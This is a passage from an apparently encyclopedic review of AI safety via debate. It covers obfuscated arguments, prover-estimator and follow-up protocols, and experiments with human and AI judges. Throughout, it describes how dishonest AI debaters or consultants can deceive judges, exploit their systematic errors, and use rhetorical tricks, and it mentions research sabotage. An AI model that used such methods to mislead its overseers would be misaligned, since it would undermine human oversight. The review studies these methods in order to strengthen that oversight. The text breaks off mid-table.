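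| A calculation needs all of its 1,000 steps | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

If the rules allow a ρ of 4, the lower two arguments violate the stability assumption, even if every study and every step is right.

The assumption is needed because Bob could be the dishonest debater. Suppose all ten sections of the bridge calculation are right, but Bob again says that one of them is wrong and gives each a 90% chance of being right. Bob has rejected a true conclusion outright, but Alice gains only 0.1 by correctly saying that 90% is too low. With 1,000 separate steps, she would gain only 0.001. It is harder for Bob to lie about the 66 studies, because to deny that most studies support the drug, he has to give some of the 66 a probability of 74% or less, and Alice can pick one of those.

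An honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but Alice may lose with a true argument if it is unstable. The protocol treats the 1,000-step calculation as unproven either way.

Barnes objected to the paper's title for this reason. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could already stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, she argued, and the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Her objection seems right for arguments in which every step matters. But the protocol does better than ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, because it can accept a large argument that has enough surplus evidence.

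How much this achieves depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a claim has one whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the basic judgments behind it, because a majority vote over the evidence can be correct even when some of the evidence is wrong. The judge then has to work out whether the evidence is independent, since ten studies that rely on the same faulty dataset are little better than one. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent evidence.

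Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and debate only less precise claims.

The version of the theorem published in 2025 used a definition of stability that made the main proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026 with their names added.

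### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a protocol that needs no betting. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob can then either win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors, or pick a part for Alice to defend next.

With a stable argument, Bob can pick a claim at random and have a reasonable chance of finding a lie. If Alice falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of the 66 must be lies, so a random pick finds one more than a quarter of the time. Suppose that each study's validity rests on 99 further claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more. Bob then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim in each debate, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking everything would mean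 judging 970,299 claims.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, while the earlier protocol's holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

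They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, because finding a false part takes at least on the order of ρ^d queries. If the best argument for the bridge is a calculation that needs all 1,000 steps, the number of queries is in the thousands or not far below. To get past this limit, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people's judgments are structured.

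Barnes has suggested looking for a way to recognise arguments whose flaws, if any, the debaters would easily find. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in a proof is true, so their failure to object to a long proof may be some evidence that it is correct, even if the proof is not stable.

### Do AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments?

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts, penalising it by the squared difference between its probability and the verdict, and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

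The training did not work. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting state. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover split a claim into parts that were barely related to it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, and argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because a model that cannot split a claim sensibly gives the estimator little to learn from under any incentives. The debates were also short, and Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the study does not show whether the method works against the arguments it was designed for.

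Earlier experiments had not settled how often the problem arises either. Irving wrote in 2025 that the debate experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect it. One reason may be their standard of success. An experiment that tests only whether debate beats a baseline can succeed even if a dishonest debater wins many debates. Barnes recommended testing whether well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably.

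The answer matters because the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, which uses debate to argue that an AI system is safe, depends on a solution to obfuscated arguments. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. In his proposal, two debaters read a proof in a textbook and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge cannot see the proof. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics does not settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence for that.

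## Do debates between AIs help people judge correctly?

Theorems about debate describe ideal judges and debaters, but experiments have measured how often real people choose the right answer after reading a debate. People have judged much better when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read. Debate helped less on factual questions with no such text, and not at all when judges could skim the text themselves.

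### Short debates about stories

The earliest of these experiments used hard questions about science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three passages copied from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between two answers to each question, with 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words. They sometimes saw the story alone, sometimes with the selected passages, and sometimes with the passages and both arguments.

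The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not help. One possible reason is that the writers argued independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false arguments.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether debate helps judges when each argument is followed by a rebuttal. They gave the judges up to five minutes and kept only the 16 who had done best in a pilot. With only the story and passages, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. Rewarding judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure did not make the arguments useful.

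### Debates about stories that the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge completely. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted verbatim. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. The debates were also about a third shorter.

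The consultants quoted an average of 5.8% of the story and the debaters 3.5%, so the amount of quotation does not explain why debate did better. Which passages the judge saw mattered more. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a reason to quote that evidence, as the insurer had a reason to produce the photographs in the warehouse case. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a debater needs less evidence for a claim when the judge can see that the opponent has not refuted it.

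The judge still reached the wrong verdict in some debates. In a quarter of these, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Consultants defended the wrong answer half the time, and when they did, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants had defended the right answer 86% of the time, and judges had reacted in the same way, judges would have been right in 84% of consultancies, the same as in debates. The experiment therefore supports debate mainly as protection against an adviser who is often wrong or dishonest.

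Michael and colleagues found no such advantage when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

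In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better arguments from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Software marked which quotations matched the story. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

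Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, measured by how often a judge chose a debater's answer. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants, however, made verdicts less accurate. If this holds generally, developers could improve debaters by rewarding them for winning, without knowing the right answers.

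However, the judges in this part of the experiment were AI models. Michael said in 2024 that consultants could exploit the AI judge too easily because it believed them about 90% of the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right in 54% of consultancies. Such a trusting judge makes consultancy look worse than a more sceptical one would.

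### What the hidden text contributes

When the judge can't see the story, some of the benefit of debate may come from quoting the right passage rather than from better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that experiments with hidden stories are therefore a limited test of the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

The results from Parrish and colleagues fit this explanation, since selected passages helped their judges and arguments did not. But the debaters in the later experiment probably did more than find passages. Michael and colleagues used only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation would rarely settle the answer and the debaters had to interpret what they quoted. A direct test would compare full debates with the same quotations presented without the arguments, while keeping the story hidden from the judges.

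### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had not read the stories they were asked about, so they rarely started with a view. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People who use AI to check a claim about vaccines or the climate often start with a much firmer opinion.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, comparing those who held mainstream beliefs with those who were sceptical of them. They also tested AI judges, some of which they told to adopt a persona with particular beliefs. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy, and the AI judges with personas were more accurate than the people and the AI judges without personas. Rahman and colleagues concluded that debate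 was a promising way to make oversight less vulnerable to bias.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, on which people would have weaker opinions. They wrote pairs of opposing statements on ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the printing of human organs. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it funded research into such flights and then concluded they were not viable.

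Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement, read or took part in an exchange, and chose again. They could not look anything up. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no verified quotations, so judges could tell real evidence from invented evidence only through the opponent's replies.

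Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate group started below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people changing their minds at random. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing either, since with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence that the debates helped:

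| | Started wrong and switched | Started right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy moved people towards the truth about as often as away from it, as one would expect if they followed a consultant who was wrong half the time. Debate moved people towards the truth much more often than away. If debate changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones, at the same rates, a group that started with 50% accuracy would have reached about 62%. A group that started above roughly 77% would have become less accurate, as happens when a chatbot that is usually right is asked whether it is sure.

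People who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, and those who started with a true one improved from 62% to 70%, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. Debate seems to have weakened false beliefs without fully correcting them.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

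### Several human judges

Carro and colleagues also asked whether several judges do better than one. They took judges who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three after the fact, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority chose the right statement in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

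These gains of about 19 points come mainly from the debate, because the "before" figures also use voting. Voting added little in a pooled sample of people who had read debates, where individuals were right 61.3% of the time and simple majorities 62.5%. A majority of three such judges would be right about 67% of the time if their errors were independent, but people who read the same debate are likely to be misled by the same arguments. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the net result by only two groups out of 72.

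Judges' confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Judges in the pooled sample who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. They made up about 28% of the sample, so anyone relying only on them would need another way to settle most questions.

In one experiment, discussing a debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after three to ten minutes of discussion it was 62.2%. Their confidence kept rising, which suggests that agreement in the group reassured people without giving them better reasons.

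### The same debates before AI judges

When Carro and colleagues showed the debates to AI models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, most did not benefit:

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
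| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little room to improve. The accuracy of two of the three small models depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These two models favoured whichever argument came first, so their lower scores are not evidence that the false arguments were more convincing.

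To create more errors for debate to correct, Carro and colleagues also gave the models a true or false general belief in their instructions. The results again varied by model. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if given good enough reasons, so a model that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction.

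### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues then put AI judges with true and false beliefs on the same panel. After reading the debate, the judges exchanged written arguments and answered again. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models and gave each judge a different persona. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In the mixed panels, they gave up a wrong answer more often:

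| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Mixing different models as judges had a statistically clear effect only in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels, while accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven identical models. Forcing agreement did more harm, lowering the share of correct group decisions from 49.0% to 44.0% when three identical judges had to reach a consensus.

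Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, which would count against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their alternative explanation is that the models may have held the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. The exchanges are weak evidence about debaters who compete to win, because the judges were discussing beliefs they had just been told to hold and had no reward for exposing an error. The exchanges do show that a majority among copies of one model can lead a correct dissenter to give in. Mixing the judges seems to protect against this, although it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas were responsible.

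### Why the results differ

The experiments on people differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Debaters | What judges had besides the arguments | Accuracy without arguments | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | The story for five minutes and selected passages | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | not tested | 74% | 84% |
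| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Access to evidence probably explains much of the variation in results. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment could look for the answer themselves, so arguments could help them less. Khan and colleagues' judges could not do this, but they could trust the quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had nothing they could trust, and their verdicts were the least reliable. If the two answers start out equally likely to be right, a verdict from Khan and colleagues' judges has a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with about 1.4 for Carro and colleagues' judges.

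Debate beat consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo but not with GPT-4. The debaters' skill could explain the difference, since both models argued about the same kind of story. Michael and colleagues had expected skill to matter, arguing that a more skilful consultant can hide more from the judge, whereas a more skilful debater also faces a more skilful opponent.

The judges had different amounts of practice, too. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, and Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the best 21. Carro and colleagues showed each judge only one debate. Some of the difference between 88% and 58% may therefore come from the judges' experience, but none of these experiments varied practice while keeping the task the same.

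All of these debates were also free-form. Unlike in the prime-counting game, no rule required the debaters to narrow their dispute to one small claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. The experiments in the table cannot show whether people would judge more accurately if the debates were more structured.

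The contrast between human and AI judges is the hardest to explain. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments improved even though they presumably knew less about the topics than any of the models. People may be better than models at weighing two opposed arguments, or they may have had more errors to correct. A fair test would need questions on which people and models start with the same accuracy, without anyone telling the models what to believe.

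## Do debates help a weaker AI judge a stronger one?

Researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge in debate experiments because it is cheaper and faster than hiring people. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first such test across many kinds of task. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets and made each question a choice between two answers. Three sets came with an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last set used images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

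Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Compared with judges answering alone, the results were mixed. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article helped more. On the five sets with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

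Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They also suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to weigh two opposing arguments. If so, judges might improve with practice.

### Advisers who choose their own answer

Ordinary consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions with no hidden information, and 71% of the questions with images.

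Kenton and colleagues therefore also measured open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own choice, and open debate, where one debater defends its own choice and the other must oppose it. They used only existing exchanges, selecting those in which a model's assigned answer matched its own choice.

Open debate did not make judges more accurate overall. Judges did better with open consultancy when there was a hidden article. On the other tasks, the weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, and the strongest judge did about equally well with both. But open consultants were equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. With open debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices than with open consultancy, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

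A made-up example shows how a less accurate judge can be more useful. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who hears only the model accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and so judges about 77 of the 100 correctly. A judge who also hears an opponent accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and so judges about 75 correctly. But this second judge is 1.6 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one (0.8 / 0.5). The first judge is equally likely to approve either, so training on that judge's approval would reward wrong answers as readily as right ones.

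### A critic that is free to agree

In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, the opponent had to object even when the chosen answer was right. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a test of a proposer-critic format without this requirement:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and says whether it agrees, giving reasons.
3. The two make two rounds of speeches. Neither sees the other's speech from the current round while writing its own.
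4. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the whole exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

They compared this with open consultancy and with showing the judge only the solution. The judge saw the same solution in every format, so any difference came from what the models said about it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A correct program had to pass hidden tests, and each puzzle required the solver to work out a rule from examples and produce the exact answer grid.

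Because most of the solutions were correct, a judge could score well on accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. For each of the two kinds, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. For the first, a hit is a right solution that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong solution that it approves, and a miss is a right solution that it rejects. For the second, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right solution that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that it approves.

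Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all of them has 60% accuracy. Its F1 is 0.75 for right solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A judge that approves 45 of the right solutions and rejects 25 of the wrong ones has 70% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.69.

Debate raised macro-F1 substantially in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two:

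| Task | Debaters | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 16 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 |

The experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in the last two pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions.

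In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct solutions about as often. Fewer wrong approvals matter in training because approving a wrong answer reinforces the model's flawed reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the opposite mistake when it saw only the solutions, rejecting many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points and of incorrect solutions by 9.

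### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measured this ability by macro-F1, using the critic's decisions to agree or disagree and the judge's verdicts on the solution alone. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings where debate helped. It scored slightly lower than the judge for gpt-oss and less than one point higher for the smaller Qwen models.

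The debating models in every pairing were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60–74% of the tasks but correctly classified 76–91% of the solutions. Debate still failed in two pairings, so the critic's advantage at checking was not enough to make it work.

A further experiment changed the judge while keeping the debates the same. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the debaters. They also tried both judges with simpler instructions that no longer told them to distrust the proposer's defence or to work through an example before deciding:

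| Judge | Instructions | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 |

The better the judge did without a critic, the less the critic added, because scores with debate hardly changed. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. A weak judge could therefore catch up with the critic but did not do much better. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. The judge is needed when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were not instructed to mislead anyone.

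### Whether the judge checks the criticism

Elasky and colleagues' other condition for a judge to benefit is that it must check the criticism, not just summarise it. They reviewed the judges' explanations for correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 88–100% of cases with consultancy and 91–100% with debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

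The evidence for this condition is weaker. In all five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a good critic faces a judge that does no checking. A judge may also do some working and still reach the critic's conclusion. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account from June 2026, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The paper concludes that the judge was probably just accepting the critic's verdict, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because problems that the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too.

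Elasky and colleagues describe the two conditions as a hypothesis that fits their five pairings. Both failures involved code and smaller models, so general ability could explain the pattern instead. Each judge also came from the same model family as its debaters, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

They recommend checking both conditions on the intended kind of task before using debate to score answers. That requires sample tasks with known answers, which may be hard to get for the work debate is meant to supervise.

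### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

The June update added competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy by 16 points of macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pairing and by 6 points for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing from debate on code. The smaller Qwen pairing's 3-point gain was not statistically significant. With these results, debate had helped in five of eight tests.

But consultancy was an easy baseline to beat in mathematics, because hearing the proposer's defence made all three judges worse than seeing the solution alone:

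| Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate scored 5 points higher than the solution alone for the larger Qwen pairing, almost the same for gpt-oss, and 5 points lower for the smaller Qwen pairing. With gpt-oss, the critic seems only to have undone the harm from the proposer's defence. In the successful code and logic pairings, debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points, so the choice of baseline does not explain those results.

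In the comments under the update, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with hidden stories, questioned the use of macro-F1. The metric favours judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers, so debate could score better even if the judges were guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the larger Qwen pairing on code, random guesses with the same approval rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That difference accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain.

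They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions approved and the share of wrong ones rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50% on this measure, however often it approves. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three successful code and logic pairings and by about 6 points in the two successful mathematics pairings. The gains in ordinary accuracy were smaller, at 8 to 11 points for code and logic and 2.5 to 5 points for mathematics.

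Michael also objected that letting the critic agree makes the format equivalent to giving a grader extra help, whereas scalable oversight research is meant to test adversarial settings. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was collaborative. Their results are therefore good evidence for getting an honest second opinion from a more capable model, but they do not show what a weak judge would do when one side is trying to deceive it.

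### Removing the rebuttals

In the three successful code and logic pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time, and the two groups' macro-F1 scores did not differ significantly. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

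The gain came from the critic, not from giving the judge more to read. On coding tasks, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended a separate solution. The larger Qwen pairing did not improve significantly, and the smaller one did 6 points worse. For a single verdict, they suggest a procedure that uses less compute, with one answer, one independent critique and one judge.

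Rebuttals may have had little chance to help the judge in these debates. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, so proposers seldom had to answer a false objection. A critic told to attack every solution would raise many more false objections, and the proposer's reply would then be more useful to the judge.

### Harder questions and unreliable answer keys

Debate has done worse in other recent tests. Most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments gained nothing clear from it, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found that two weak judges did no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues put expert-level multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models and kept the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model then defended its own answer before GPT-4o-mini or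 Gemma 3 4B:

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, neither replying to the other | 57.0% |

Judges scored much higher with debate than alone, but the whole improvement could have come from reducing the options to two. One of the two debaters was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better when the models did not respond to each other than when they debated. They did better still, at 62.1%, when the models tried to settle their disagreement together. A judge who always chose the more accurate model in each pair would have scored about 65%, but would not know in advance which model that was.

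Accuracy varied widely around this average, depending on the task. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right after 64% of debates between one pair of models and 69% of debates between the other pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it was right after only 35% and 33%, so the debater with the wrong answer usually won. Gemma 3 4B stayed at or below about 52% on every set of questions. These results fit Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that a judge can be too weak to learn from a debate. They also suggest that a judge that does adequately on one set of questions may fail on a harder one.

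In experiments like these, a faulty answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier test by Elasky and colleagues on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the programs the benchmark marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faults in the benchmark, and an AI-assisted review later flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten dates for 1 to 10 January, and the judge approved, but the benchmark's test required nine.

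Scoring a debate only by whether the final answer matches an accurate key can count poor reasoning as a success. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates on mathematics, the proposer reached the right number through a step it had not justified, and the critic accepted the step without checking it.

Elasky and colleagues hope critics will help with work such as designing experiments, where a judge might overlook a hidden assumption, but they have not tested this. On a task of this kind, checking AI safety research for deliberate errors, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate did little or no better than a single judge.

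## How can a debater win without being right?

A debater can benefit from any mistake the judge tends to make. How much harm this does depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors mostly cancel out over many independent verdicts, which is why repeating a doubly-efficient debate makes its result more reliable. Training also averages over many verdicts, so Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out there too and worry only about systematic ones.

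A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up. Suppose a judge is right about 95 of every 100 kinds of claim but always wrong about the other five. A debater who can make the dispute depend on one of those five will win every time, and repeating the debate will not help. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do against a debater who knows the judge's weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues leave open how rare systematic errors would have to be for debate to be safe.

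### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone could change people's verdicts. They used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Each debater described the facts, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any.

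The researchers made a plain version of each debate and then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles:

| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
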